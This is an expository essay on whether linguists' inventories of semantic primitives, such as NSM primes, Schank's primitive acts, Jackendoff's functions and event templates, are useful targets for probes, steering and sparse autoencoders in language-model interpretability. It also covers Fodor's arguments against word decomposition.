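# Are linguists' semantic primitives the right inventory to search for in language models?

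## What it means to search a language model for basic concepts

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One place they could start is with a list of basic meanings from linguistics. Some linguists hold that the many thousands of word meanings in a language are built from a small set of basic ones, and several have proposed a list, or *inventory*, of that set. The inventory of Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM) theory, for instance, has about 65 entries, including WANT and KNOW. NSM's supporters call these entries *semantic primes*, and hold that they cannot be defined in simpler terms and that every language can express them.

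A researcher with a few weeks and a fixed computing budget could write example sentences for each of the 65 meanings on the linguists' list and look for a trace of each one in the numbers the model computes. Or she could set the list aside, train a second network to break those numbers into recurring parts, and try to name the parts.

The two methods differ a good deal in how much computing they need. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), searching for listed concepts requires fitting one classifier per concept, which takes little computing once somebody has labelled the sentences. Training a network to find the parts takes hours on a small model and far more on a large one. A public collection of over 400 such networks for Google's Gemma 2 models took more than 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Both methods rely on assumptions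 about how a model stores concepts.

### Activations, features and directions

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's *activation* at that layer. The activation, written h, contains D numbers, where D is typically in the thousands. We can picture h as an arrow in a space with D dimensions.

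A *feature* is a property that the model represents in its activations: the text is in French, the sentence mentions a dog, somebody in the story wants something. The usual working assumption is that each feature has its own *direction*, a vector in the same space, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions for whatever features are present:

h ≈ s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + … + s_M d_M

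Here M is the number of features, d_i is the direction of feature i, and s_i is the strength of that feature for this token. Most of the strengths are zero for any one token. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give a practical reason to expect features to lie along directions. A typical layer begins by taking weighted sums of the numbers it receives, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out such a feature in a single step. They are less sure what a feature is. One definition they consider is a property that humans can understand, but they are wary of it because a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might rely on some chemical structure that people do not yet understand. Under that definition, a search would exclude unfamiliar concepts from the start.

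A layer with D dimensions has room for only D directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with D. If features may overlap slightly, a layer can therefore store more of them than it has dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. The overlap causes interference, because a measurement along one direction also picks up a little of its neighbours. This interference stays low as long as few features are active at once.

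Shi and colleagues work through the general form of the following small case. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and has to store WANT, KNOW and CAUSE, with their three directions placed in the plane at 120 degrees to one another. If a token involves only KNOW, with strength 2, then measuring along the three directions gives −1 for WANT, 2 for KNOW and −1 for CAUSE. Setting the negative values to zero gives exactly the right answer. If WANT and KNOW are both present with strength 1, each measures one half, so the same procedure finds the right concepts but halves their strengths. If all three are present equally, they cancel and the activation is zero, the same as for a token that involves none of them, so no method of reading the activation can tell the two cases apart.

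A list of 65 meanings would never force a layer with thousands of dimensions into superposition, but everything else the model has to store might. If every activation were a plain sum of 65 fixed directions, all the activations at a layer would lie in a subspace of at most 65 dimensions, leaving the rest of the space unused. Proponents of semantic primes can reject this picture because a sentence is more than a collection of basic meanings, but they then need to explain how those meanings combine other than by addition.

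### Probes and steering

A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict a property she has labelled. For KNOW, she would collect sentences, mark the ones in which somebody knows something, run them all through the model and save each sentence's activation h at one layer. Training the probe means finding a vector v and a number c such that v·h + c is positive for the marked sentences and negative for the others. She could also use a cruder method, without training, and subtract the average activation of the unmarked sentences from the average of the marked ones. Either method gives her a direction that she can label KNOW.

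A high probe score shows only that the activations carry information about the property, and it needs controls, since a linear probe can read many properties even from a network with random weights. A linear probe can also score poorly on a feature that other methods could recover almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues consider two features that share a single number, h = f_1 − f_2, where each feature equals 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise. The best linear probe for f_1 explains half of its variance, however rare the features become. A readout that sets negative values to zero explains a share of 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 99% when p is 0.01, because it is wrong only when both features equal 1.

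*Steering* tests whether a direction does anything. The researcher adds it to the activations while the model is running and leaves the model's weights alone:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength of the push. To remove a feature, she subtracts the part of h along d. If pushing along the KNOW direction produces better-informed characters, and removing it produces stories with mistakes about who knows what, that is some evidence that the direction is labeled correctly.

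Researchers can also find a direction without a probe. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) compares activations for texts that carry one emotion with activations for texts that carry others, and uses the main axis of difference as the direction. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from probes and steers along a joy–anger axis. Three raters, who did not know the direction of steering, agreed that the tone changed as intended. Steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger turned it into garbled profanity, so a steering test needs to measure more than whether the intended change occurred.

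### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need labels. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does without them. It is a network that takes in an activation, re-describes it as a short list of active ingredients, and rebuilds the activation from those. In the basic version that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe, with the symbols changed slightly, there are two steps:

z = f(W_e h + b_e)

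ĥ = W_d z + b_d

In the encoding step, h is the activation with its D numbers, W_e is a matrix of learned weights with K rows and D columns, and b_e is a learned list of K offsets. The function f is usually the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result z, called the *code*, has K numbers, where K is much larger than D.

In the decoding step, W_d is a matrix with D rows and K columns, b_d is a list of D offsets, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_d is a direction in activation space. The K columns together form the dictionary, and the entry z_i is how much of column i goes into the reconstruction.

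Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the following quantity small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The other term, λ‖z‖₁, is the sparsity penalty, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the code and λ is a positive number that the researcher picks. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more columns than dimensions can rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways, nearly all of them meaningless. The penalty pushes the SAE to use few active entries. Raising λ reduces the number of active entries but makes the reconstruction worse, so the researcher has to choose a compromise. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

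The resulting directions have no names. To name entry i, a researcher gathers the texts on which z_i is highest and asks a person, or more often another language model, what they have in common. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, did this for 36,864 entries from SmolLM2, a small open model. Some of their descriptions concern keyboard shortcuts, dashes and the word "click" in software instructions. Dictionaries for larger models can have millions of entries, and Marcílio-Jr and Eler point out that people can examine only a small fraction of those by hand.

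### Supervised and unsupervised search

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish searches that take concepts as input from searches that produce them as output. Looking for 65 listed meanings is *supervised search*, because the researcher supplies the concepts and checks the model for each. Training an SAE and interpreting its entries afterwards is *unsupervised search*.

Supervised search assumes that the list is worth checking and that people can label examples of each item consistently, which is easier for "is in French" than for a meaning as abstract as KNOW. It also cannot find concepts outside the list. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, criticize probing in general on these grounds, arguing that a fixed set of concepts may miss novel representations that the model has learned.

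Unsupervised search has its own assumptions, including that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed stock. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a consequence of this assumption. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of at most k directions from the stock, the directions do not overlap too much, and the inputs explore every combination of k directions richly enough. Then any smaller dictionary of directions that also describes every activation exactly, and meets the same condition on overlap, must use at least twice as many directions for some inputs.

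The linguists' lists and SAEs are at opposite ends of that trade-off. NSM has a tiny dictionary and long descriptions. Its *explications* paraphrase a word's meaning using only primes or words already explicated. An SAE has an enormous dictionary, and its training penalizes long descriptions. Shi and colleagues note that using one entry for a combination of properties can incur a smaller penalty than using two entries for the parts. So if an SAE has no entry for WANT or KNOW, the model may not represent that concept separately, or the penalty may have kept the SAE from giving it its own entry.

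Peng, Kleinberg and Garg describe a pressure in the opposite direction, towards separate words for separate things. Someone who looked out every day at a tree beside a sidewalk might coin the word "sidewalktree", but would then need another word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own. Separate words for the tree and the sidewalk work better. The three researchers connect this to Swadesh lists, which collect concepts that nearly all languages have words for, and suggest that sparse descriptions generally tend towards shared concepts. This supports primes less than it might seem to. Swadesh lists include "knee" and "river", and a concept can be shared by every language without being part of any other concept.

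Peng, Movva and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it in advance. It may be ordinary once she sees it, as when surprise turns out to predict which headlines people click on. An *unfamiliar concept* is instead a distinction that a model uses and for which people have no adequate concept. An SAE might well have a separate entry for such a distinction, but the naming step would still have to describe it in human words, and the description could easily be vague or wrong.

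### Four things "the right inventory" could mean

If the researcher says that the 65 primes are the right inventory for her model, she could mean at least four things. Shi and colleagues grade claims about single features on six levels, from the claim that the activations carry some information about the feature to an account that correctly predicts the results of new interventions. They warn against taking evidence for one level as evidence for another, and the same caution applies to claims about whole inventories.

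A researcher who claims to have found the semantic primes in a language model might mean only that a probe can accurately detect each one from the model's activations on sentences the probe wasn't trained on. This is the easiest claim to test and the weakest. All 65 primes could pass the test along with ten thousand other properties, such as "is about basketball", and then the result wouldn't distinguish the primes from those other properties.

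She might mean that the model uses these concepts. To test this, she needs to intervene on the model. Changing its representation of KNOW should change what it writes about knowledge, and the change should come through the mechanism she claims, not just from damage to the text. But a model can also use concepts that aren't basic. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and turned it up to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every answer, though no linguist would propose the bridge as a primitive.

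The claim closest to what the linguists mean is that the model's other concepts are combinations of the listed ones. "Give", "sell" and "lend" all involve a transfer of possession, which Roger Schank called ATRANS in his list of *event primitives*, or basic elements of event meaning. If a model composes these verbs from parts, its representation of "sell" should contain a component that "give" and "lend" share, and changing that component should affect all three in a predictable way. Recovering ATRANS and steering with it would not show that the model composes the verbs this way, because it could have a separate, self-contained entry for each verb and another for ATRANS.

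Composition also requires some form of *role binding*, a record of which participant fills which role. "Anna teaches Ben" and "Ben teaches Anna" involve the same people and the same action, so a model that only summed one direction for each could not tell the sentences apart.

Or she might mean that the primes together account for most of what the model does. This is *coverage*, and a figure for it means little unless we know how it was measured. One measure is the share of the variance in the activations that the listed directions reproduce. Another is how much worse the model predicts text when its activations are replaced with reconstructions from those directions. The two can disagree, because a direction along which activations vary a great deal may have little effect on the output. Coverage of variance is also trivial to achieve with a long enough list, since any D independent directions,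 even random ones, can reconstruct every activation in a D-dimensional layer exactly. High coverage of variance is therefore impressive only if the list is short or few of its items are active at a time.

Either of these claims could be true without the other. Every noun and verb in a model could be a combination of primes even if most of the model's activity involved list markers, keyboard shortcuts and other things that no theory of word meaning addresses. Conversely, a dictionary with a million entries could cover nearly everything without containing anything basic. A linguist could accept that the primes have poor coverage and still reasonably hold the theory. Poor coverage would be a more serious problem for someone auditing a model for dangerous behaviour, because an audit that relied on the inventory would miss whatever the inventory leaves out.

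## The inventories linguists have proposed

The 65 primes are only one of the lists a researcher could search for in a language model. Three others go back to the 1970s. One was designed to let a computer store what sentences mean and draw conclusions from them. The other two were designed to explain facts about grammar, such as why English uses so many of the same verbs for moving things and for owning them. The creators of the three lists also disagreed about what justifies including an item.

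### Semantic primes

Leibniz believed in an "alphabet of human thoughts", a set of indefinable concepts that people combine to form all their other ideas. Wierzbicka (2021), in *"Semantic Primitives", fifty years later*, traces her list of semantic primitives to him. The Polish linguist Andrzej Bogusławski revived the idea in 1963, and she published a first list of 14 entries in 1972, 11 of which she still defends. In 1973 she moved to Australia, where colleagues later tested the list on languages such as Yankunytjatjara, Ewe and Mbula. The list grew from the mid-1980s and had 61 entries by 2006. It had 63 in 2011, according to *Concept list Goddard 2011 63* in Concepticon, an online collection of such lists, and 65 in 2014, when Wierzbicka and her main collaborator, Cliff Goddard, concluded that they had found all the primitives.

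Griffith University's *Chart of NSM Semantic Primes* (2017) has these entries, with one form of each:

| Subject | Primes |
|---|---|
| People and things | I, YOU, SOMEONE, SOMETHING, PEOPLE, BODY |
| Kinds and parts | KIND, PART |
| Picking out and counting | THIS, THE SAME, OTHER, ONE, TWO, SOME, ALL, MUCH, LITTLE |
| Judging and describing | GOOD, BAD, BIG, SMALL |
| Mind | THINK, KNOW, WANT, DON'T WANT, FEEL, SEE, HEAR |
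| Speech | SAY, WORDS, TRUE |
| Actions and events | DO, HAPPEN, MOVE, TOUCH |
| Being and owning | BE (SOMEWHERE), BE (SOMEONE/SOMETHING), THERE IS, (IS) MINE |
| Life | LIVE, DIE |
| Time | TIME, NOW, BEFORE, AFTER, A LONG TIME, A SHORT TIME, FOR SOME TIME, MOMENT |
| Place | PLACE, HERE, ABOVE, BELOW, FAR, NEAR, ON ONE SIDE, INSIDE |
| Logic | NOT, MAYBE, CAN, BECAUSE, IF |
| Degree and likeness | VERY, MORE, LIKE |

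WANT is on the list because anyone who tries to explain it ends up using "wish" or "desire", and then has to explain those using "want". Researchers who study a new language can look for the primes with a standard list of 150 sentences, published on the theory's website, NSM Approach.

Wierzbicka requires every language to be able to express each prime, but primes and words need not match one to one. A prime may have several forms in one language, as English has both "other" and "else", and a single word may express several primes if the grammar around it differs. Some linguists report that Warlpiri, an Australian language, has no word for "part", as in "part of the body". Wierzbicka replies that its speakers can say that a body has many "things", and that "things" here means parts. Nicholas Evans, whom she quotes, is not persuaded. He thinks that languages may share a core of primes, with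 each adding some of its own. I don't take a side in this disagreement.

 
The more surrounding context a linguist may call on to identify a prime, the harder it becomes to find a language that lacks one.

The primes come with a grammar. Griffith University's chart lists the sentence frames each prime can occur in. For example, someone can do something to someone else, but DO takes no "about" phrase. KNOW takes no "that" clause, so a writer has to describe the situation first and then add "I know it". The rules also exclude relative clauses, comparisons with "than", and the words "and", "or" and "make". This grammar lets NSM's proponents explain a sentence as more than a sum of basic meanings. DON'T WANT has its own entry alongside NOT and WANT, so they evidently don't think its meaning is just those two put together.

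Wierzbicka's explication of "head", in the sense of a person's head, first places it among other parts: "people's bodies have many parts, this is one of them". It then describes how people can think about this part, without using anatomy. The description covers shape, size and position ("it is round, it is big, it is above everything else"), then control ("I can move it when I want"), and finally a purpose ("because people's bodies have this part, people can think"). Nearly all of these words are primes. An exception is "round", which NSM researchers call a *semantic molecule*, a more complex meaning that serves as a unit in explications.

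*Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models* (Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a researcher writes an explication. She collects examples of a word in use, drafts a paraphrase, and substitutes it for the word to see whether the meaning survives. She also checks that the paraphrase supports the same conclusions and contains nothing superfluous. There is no formula for this, and one explication can take an expert weeks or months.

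Baartmans and colleagues tried to automate the substitution test. They hide a word w in a passage x, ask a language model to guess it, and measure how much an explication e helps:

Δ = log p(w | x, e) − log p(w | x)

A large positive Δ means the explication made the right word much more likely. But a good crossword clue would do that too, so they add checks in which they remove lines from the explication and sentences from the passage.

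The list has also changed since 2014, though its length has not. It used to contain HAVE, which Goddard and Wierzbicka replaced with BE SOMEONE'S and then with (IS) MINE. *‘It’s mine!’ Re-thinking the conceptual semantics of “possession” through NSM* (Goddard and Wierzbicka 2016) argues that ownership rests on a first-person thought, "this is mine", which can't be reduced to anything simpler, and that a thing belongs to someone else if that person can say "it is mine" about it. A probe for HAVE built in 2013 would have tested a hypothesis that its proponents have since given up.

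### Schank's primitive acts

Roger Schank, who worked on programs that could understand text, proposed in *The Primitive ACTs of Conceptual Dependency* (1975) that memory should store each meaning in a single standard form. People can say the same thing in many ways, so a memory that stored their actual words would constantly have to check whether two records meant the same thing. The standard form could not contain words, because words are ambiguous and overlap in meaning.

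In his theory, Conceptual Dependency, every event has an actor, an act, and a set of roles that depend on the act. Six acts do most of the work:

| Act | What happens | Roles | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATRANS | A relationship such as ownership passes to someone | actor, object, recipient | give, take, buy |
| PTRANS | An object changes its physical location | actor, object, direction | go, fly |
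| PROPEL | An actor applies force to an object | actor, object, direction | push, pull, kick |
| MTRANS | Information passes between animals, or within one | actor, object, recipient | tell, see, remember |
| MBUILD | An animal makes new information from old | actor, with facts and beliefs as input | imagine, consider |
| INGEST | An animal takes something into its body | actor, object, direction | eat, breathe |

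Five more, GRASP, ATTEND, SPEAK, MOVE and EXPEL, mainly describe how somebody performs another act. To kick a ball, for example, is to PROPEL it by moving (MOVE) a foot. Schank had also recently added PLAN, for choosing the steps towards a goal, which brings his total to twelve. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (Balogh, 2026) gives about 11 instead, and UT Austin's lecture notes, *Conceptual Dependency*, give "14 or so". Schank expected the set to change but remain very small.

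Schank chooses acts by the conclusions they support. For example, somebody who sees, hears or reads something will probably know it afterwards. Schank stores that rule once, under MTRANS, instead of separately for each verb. He leaves out a proposed act if it supports no new conclusions, and drops an existing act if another act already covers its conclusions.

This test gives him good reason to keep ATRANS and MTRANS apart. When John gives Mary a book, he no longer has it, but when he tells her a secret, he still knows it. In Balogh's representation of events of this kind, giving removes one fact and adds another, while telling only adds one.

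Schank has no primitive for knowing. In his notation, to know something is to have it in long-term memory, and to forget it is to be unable to MTRANS it out again. So he analyses a concept that Wierzbicka considers impossible to analyse.

The acts also need causal links and a larger set of states. Schank analyzes "The bees endangered Bill" as the bees doing something unspecified that could make Bill's physical state worse, so endangering is not itself an act. A program can then look up what bees do to people and fill in stinging, which it breaks down in turn. "Buy" needs two acts of ATRANS, one for the money and one for the goods, each causing the other.

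Schank claimed that acts, states and roles together could express "a large amount, if not all" of what people can say. His own examples suggest that some meaning is lost. He treats "sting" and "bite" as synonyms for the ordinary speaker. He analyses "drive" as PTRANS by means of PROPEL, and leaves the rest of what people know about driving to a *script*, a stored body of everyday knowledge. Balogh found that the acts alone fitted only about a tenth of the events in one large collection of everyday situations.

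### Jackendoff's functions

English speakers use the same verb to say that a train went to Texas and that an inheritance went to Philip. They also use one verb for keeping a book on a shelf, keeping a borrowed book, and keeping a friend waiting. Building on work by Jeffrey Gruber, Jackendoff (1975) proposes in *A System of Semantic Primitives* that such sentences share a small set of functions, and that only the kind of "location" varies.

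GO(x, y, z) means that x goes from y to z, BE(x, y) means that x is at y, and STAY(x, y) means that x stays at y. A label on the function gives the kind of location. A *positional* location is a place, and a *possessional* location is an owner. An *identificational* location is what x is, as when metal turns red, and a *circumstantial* location is a situation in which x takes part. "The train went to Texas" and "The inheritance went to Philip" both contain GO, which is positional in the first sentence and possessional in the second.

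Two more functions add an agent. CAUSE(x, e) means that x brings about the event e, and LET(x, e) means that x stops preventing it. For example, "Linda lowered the rock" uses CAUSE, while "Linda dropped the rock" uses LET.

Jackendoff supports these distinctions with tests on sentences. A BE sentence can take a point in time, as in "Max was in Africa at six o'clock", but sounds odd after "What happened was that". A STAY sentence can follow that phrase but sounds odd with a point in time. The same contrast appears in sentences about owning things and in sentences about what things are like.

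His main argument concerns inference. If somebody causes an event, the event happens, and if something goes from one place to another, it is at the first place before it is at the second:

CAUSE(x, e) → e

GO(x, y, z) at time t → BE(x, y) before t, and BE(x, z) after t

Neither rule mentions physical space, so both also apply to owners and properties. "Phil gave the bill to Lyn" implies that Phil had the bill and then Lyn had it. A function belongs on Jackendoff's list if it lets one rule replace several. He also suggests that people develop abstract thought by extending what they know about space, in line with Piaget's work on children.

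This is a claim about which meanings have the same structure, and Jackendoff leaves a lot of meaning outside it. He uses GO both for a hawk that flies to the ground and for an apple that falls there. He distinguishes flying with a note about manner, "through the air", and says a full account would have to analyse the note too.

### Event templates and roots

David Dowty's 1979 book *Word Meaning and Montague Grammar* uses a few operators, including DO, CAUSE and BECOME, to explain why verb phrases differ in how they describe events over time. "Anna ran for an hour" and "Anna built a shed in a week" are both fine, but swapping the time phrases makes both sentences odd. If Anna was running when the phone rang, then she ran, but if she was building a shed, she may never have built one. Building a shed involves activity that causes a shed to come into existence, and an interruption can prevent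 that result.

Malka Rappaport Hovav and Beth Levin developed the approach into a set of templates, with a gap for whatever is particular to a verb. In their 1998 paper *Building Verb Meanings*, an activity such as running and a change such as melting butter have templates like these:

[x ACT⟨MANNER⟩]

[[x ACT] CAUSE [BECOME [y ⟨STATE⟩]]]

With RUN in place of MANNER, the first describes somebody running. With MELTED in place of STATE, the second describes a cook melting butter, and with BROKEN it would describe a child breaking a cup.

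*The English dative alternation* (Rappaport Hovav and Levin, 2007) calls the shared part of a verb's meaning an *event schema* and the particular part a *root*, which contains whatever the verb means in every context. "Give" is unusual because its root adds nothing, so the verb means only causing somebody to have something. "Lend" adds that the possession is temporary. "Rent" also adds payment and a contract, while "promise" adds that the possession would come later and may never happen.

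Linguists include an element in a template if it helps explain how verbs behave in sentences. For example, English speakers can say "Martha gave an apple to Myrna" or "Martha gave Myrna an apple". Many linguists assign these sentences different templates. In the first, Martha causes the apple to go to Myrna, and in the second, she causes Myrna to have it. Rappaport Hovav and Levin argue that "give" has the second template in both sentences. "Throw" can have either template, since a thrown ball does travel.

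Rappaport Hovav and Levin therefore disagree with Jackendoff. They explain that by 1990 he had split his representation into two layers, one for things moving along paths and one for who affects whom. He still analyzed giving someone an apple as moving the apple along a path of possession. They reply that "give" does not describe a path, and that "to" appears because it can mark a recipient as well as a destination.

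The roots are an open class with thousands of members. Templates therefore leave most of the difference between "melt" and "break" unanalysed. Rappaport Hovav and Levin also think that much of a verb's grammar depends on its root. For example, "throw" and "ship" can both describe caused motion. "Fred threw the ball under the porch" is good English, but they reject "Fred shipped the box under the awning".

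### Scores in place of categories

All of these lists require linguists to decide which role each participant has. When Mary receives a book, for example, she could be a recipient, a destination or a beneficiary. Dowty proposed in 1991 that linguists could avoid many of these decisions by breaking the roles into properties. His *proto-agent* properties include acting on purpose, being aware of the event, causing a change in another participant, and moving. His *proto-patient* properties include changing state and being affected by another participant's action.

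A participant can have any number of proto-agent and proto-patient properties. In a typical sentence with a subject and an object, the participant with more proto-agent properties becomes the subject, and the one with more proto-patient properties becomes the object. If the totals are close, a language may allow either participant to be the subject, which is why English has both "I like it" and "It pleases me".

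Universal Decompositional Semantics, which Aaron Steven White, Benjamin Van Durme and colleagues presented in 2016, uses ratings from ordinary speakers instead of linguists' yes-or-no judgments. Its forerunner, *Semantic Proto-Roles* by Reisinger and colleagues (2015), used 18 properties, such as being aware of one's involvement, changing location, and existing after the event. Annotators rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a participant in a sentence had each property. The later project added ratings for other aspects of meaning, such as whether the event happened.

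The properties need not be basic. Researchers can use awareness without showing that it is impossible to define or that every language has a word for it, as long as annotators reasonably agree when asked about it. This makes the properties much easier to label than primes, but it also means their success would be weak evidence for any theory of primitives.

### One sentence in four notations

Suppose that John gave Mary the book, as a present. *'It's mine!'*, the 2016 paper on ownership, contains an explication of "give" that Goddard and Wierzbicka themselves call intricate. The following simpler version is an illustration built from the frames in Griffith University's chart, and not their analysis:

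- before this, John could say about this book: "it is mine"
- John wanted something to happen to this book
- because of this, John did something
- because of this, after this, Mary could say about this book: "it is mine"
- John could not say this anymore

"Book" would need an explication of its own.

For Schank, giving is the transfer of an object from the actor to the recipient, so his definition yields:

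ATRANS (actor: John; object: book; from: John; to: Mary)

He would also want an act by which John did it, such as moving his hand, which the sentence leaves open.

Jackendoff analyses "Max gave Joe the money", and changing the names gives:

CAUSE(JOHN, GO_Poss(THE BOOK, JOHN, MARY))

His rules then produce the two states, with John as the owner before the event and Mary as the owner after it.

In the schema that Rappaport Hovav and Levin assign to "give", John causes Mary to have the book. Written out with the elements of their earlier templates, which is again an illustration, it becomes:

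[[JOHN ACT] CAUSE [BECOME [MARY HAVE THE BOOK]]]

A scored analysis would be a grid of ratings instead of a formula. Presumably, John would score high for acting on purpose, the book high for changing owner and low for awareness, and Mary high for awareness but perhaps only moderately for acting on purpose.

All four notations include role binding, since they record who gave and who received, but they don't contain the same information. Only the NSM version makes explicit that John wanted something. The first three make explicit that he had owned the book, while the template includes only the result.

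That last difference matters for a sentence that Rappaport Hovav and Levin discuss, "The noise gave Terry a headache". The template fits, since the noise caused Terry to have a headache. Under Jackendoff's formula for "give", the headache would go from the noise to Terry, and his rule for GO would imply that the noise had it first. He could leave the starting point blank, but then the sentence would have a different structure from the one about Max and Joe. Schank could not use ATRANS with the noise as actor, because his actors are animate, and no one can say "it is mine" of a headache in the sense that John could of his book. A model might well use one representation of "give" for both sentences, or a separate one for each.

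### Where the lists disagree

| Inventory | Size | Must items be ordinary words? | Mental states | Does it aim at the whole meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic primes | 65, plus a grammar | Yes, or fixed phrases, in every language | Seven primes, including KNOW and WANT | Yes |
| Conceptual Dependency | 12 acts in 1975, plus more states | No, words are barred | Acts for moving and making information; knowing is a location in memory | Most or all of it, with help from scripts |
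| Jackendoff's functions (1975) | 5 functions, 4 kinds of location | No | No function of their own | No, manner stays unanalysed |
| Event templates | A few operators, thousands of roots | No | In the roots | No, mainly what affects grammar |
| Scored properties | 18 in the 2015 version | No, but annotators must understand the questions | Awareness, sentience and purpose | No, the 2015 version covers participants' roles |

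The sizes of these inventories are hard to compare because each theory also relies on different things outside its inventory. A template needs only a few operators because the root supplies the rest of the meaning. Conceptual Dependency has a dozen acts but also relies on states and scripts. Even NSM, which comes closest to a closed list, uses non-primitive molecules. In *The conceptual semantics of “money”*, Goddard, Wierzbicka and Farese treat "money" as a crucial part of the meanings of "buy", "sell" and "pay". Schank would use two transfers, one of them a transfer of money. Anyone who claims that 65 concepts, or twelve, are enough therefore needs to say what else the theory may use.

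Similar labels can also mean different things in different theories. In NSM, MOVE means movement in general, but for Schank it means moving a part of one's own body. Jackendoff's GO includes changes such as a coach turning into a pumpkin. In NSM, BECAUSE can connect one happening to another, whereas Jackendoff's CAUSE connects an agent to an event. A single probe trained on examples from all these theories and labelled "movement" or "causation" would not test any of them.

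The term "linguists' primitives" covers several hypotheses, and evidence for one can count against another. Jackendoff treats possession as a kind of location. Goddard and Wierzbicka, in *Cognitive Semantics, Linguistic Typology and Grammatical Polysemy*, deny that possession is a single category for speakers, and divide it into ownership, body parts and kinship. Rappaport Hovav and Levin accept a broad notion of having but deny that "give" involves a path. If a researcher found that a model used one direction for things changing place and things changing owner, the finding would fit Jackendoff's view. But the direction might represent only BECOME, which Rappaport Hovav and Levin's templates also contain. To favour GO over BECOME, the researcher would need to show that the model represents John as the place the book came from.

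## Whether word meanings break down into primitives at all

The choice between GO and BECOME in the meaning of "give" matters only if "give" has parts. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for decades that most ordinary words have none. In his view, "kill" expresses a single concept, KILL, which has no parts. People know that killing someone leaves them dead, but not because DIE is a component of KILL. Stainton and Viger (2000), in *Review of Concepts*, report the principle he relied on in his later work, that having one concept never requires having another, so someone could in theory have KILL without having DIE. If Fodor is right, Schank's acts, the event templates and the NSM explications may describe what people know about killing and giving, but not what the words mean.

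### "Kill" and "cause to die"

In the late 1960s, some linguists proposed that the grammar of English builds "John killed Bill" out of a hidden sentence meaning "John caused Bill to die". Fodor published three reasons for rejecting this in 1970. Harley (2004), in *Fodor & decomposition*, goes through his test sentences, which compare a single verb with the phrase that supposedly spells it out:

| What the speaker tries to do | With "cause" | With a single verb |
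|---|---|---|
| Refer back to the result | "John caused Mary to die, and it surprised me that she did so": fine | "John killed Mary, and it surprised me that she did so": odd |
| Give two dates | "Floyd caused the glass to melt on Sunday by heating it on Saturday": fine | "Floyd melted the glass on Sunday by heating it on Saturday": odd |
| Say how it happened | "John caused Bill to die by swallowing his tongue": Bill may have done the swallowing | "John killed Bill by swallowing his tongue": only John can have done it |

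In each row, speakers can do something with the phrase that they can't do with the verb. If "killed" contained a hidden sentence about somebody dying, they should be able to do it with both.

One common reply is that English "cause" is the wrong word to compare. In an example from the philosopher Jerrold Katz, a gunsmith repairs a sheriff's gun badly, the gun jams in a gunfight, and the sheriff dies. The gunsmith caused the sheriff to die, but he didn't kill him. "Kill" and "melt" describe direct causation, with little or nothing in between, whereas "cause to" also covers long chains of events. Linguists who put CAUSE in a template can say they mean only the direct kind. In that case, the sentence with two dates should sound odd, because a day's gap between the heating and the melting makes the causation indirect.

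Harley gets a similar result from grammar. "John caused Bill to die" has room for two time phrases because it has a past-tense verb and an infinitive, but "John killed Bill" has only one tense and so has room for only one, even if the verb's meaning contains two events. She explains the swallowed tongue example in much the same way. The understood subject of a "by" phrase is the nearest available subject, and the only subject in "John killed Bill" is John.

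She also has evidence that some verbs do contain a second layer. "He emptied the bottle again" can mean that he emptied it twice, or that Mary emptied it, somebody refilled it, and then he emptied it. On the second reading, "again" applies to the bottle's being empty, not to his action, so the grammar must have separate access to that part of the meaning.

Harley's defence doesn't cover every verb, though. English speakers can say "Floyd melted the glass, and I was surprised that it would do so", and she thinks this works because "melt" includes an end state that "do so" can refer to. She suspects that "kill" doesn't include one, in which case Fodor was right about his most famous example.

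Anyone who says that CAUSE means something other than "cause" also has to say what it does mean. Harley calls this the "plus-X" problem and thinks it troubled Fodor more than any of the test sentences. She suggests that CAUSE is closer to "make", as in "make Mary sick". "John made Mary sick on Tuesday by poisoning her on Monday" sounds odd, just as "melted" does with two dates.

NSM's supporters can't use a technical CAUSE, because all their primes have to be ordinary words or phrases. They could instead put the directness into the explication, which would read roughly "John did something to Bill; at the same moment something happened to Bill's body because of this; because of this, Bill died." That rules out the gunsmith but still allows Bill to die days later, so it wouldn't by itself explain why separate dates sound odd.

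### "Against Definitions"

Ten years later, Fodor, Garrett and colleagues (1980) widened the attack in *Against definitions*. They argue that theorists don't need definitions to explain how words refer to things, which inferences are valid, how people understand sentences or how they learn concepts. The paper persuaded a great many cognitive scientists that word meanings have no internal structure, though Pitt (1999), in *In defense of definitions*, thinks it should not have persuaded them.

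Part of the dispute is about inference. We can infer "Mary died" from "John killed Mary." Defining "kill" as "cause to die" supports this inference only with a further rule that whatever somebody causes happens. Jackendoff's system has that rule. Fodor and colleagues would rather write a rule for "kill" directly: if x kills y, then y dies. Such a rule, which philosophers call a *meaning postulate*, doesn't require breaking the word's meaning into parts.

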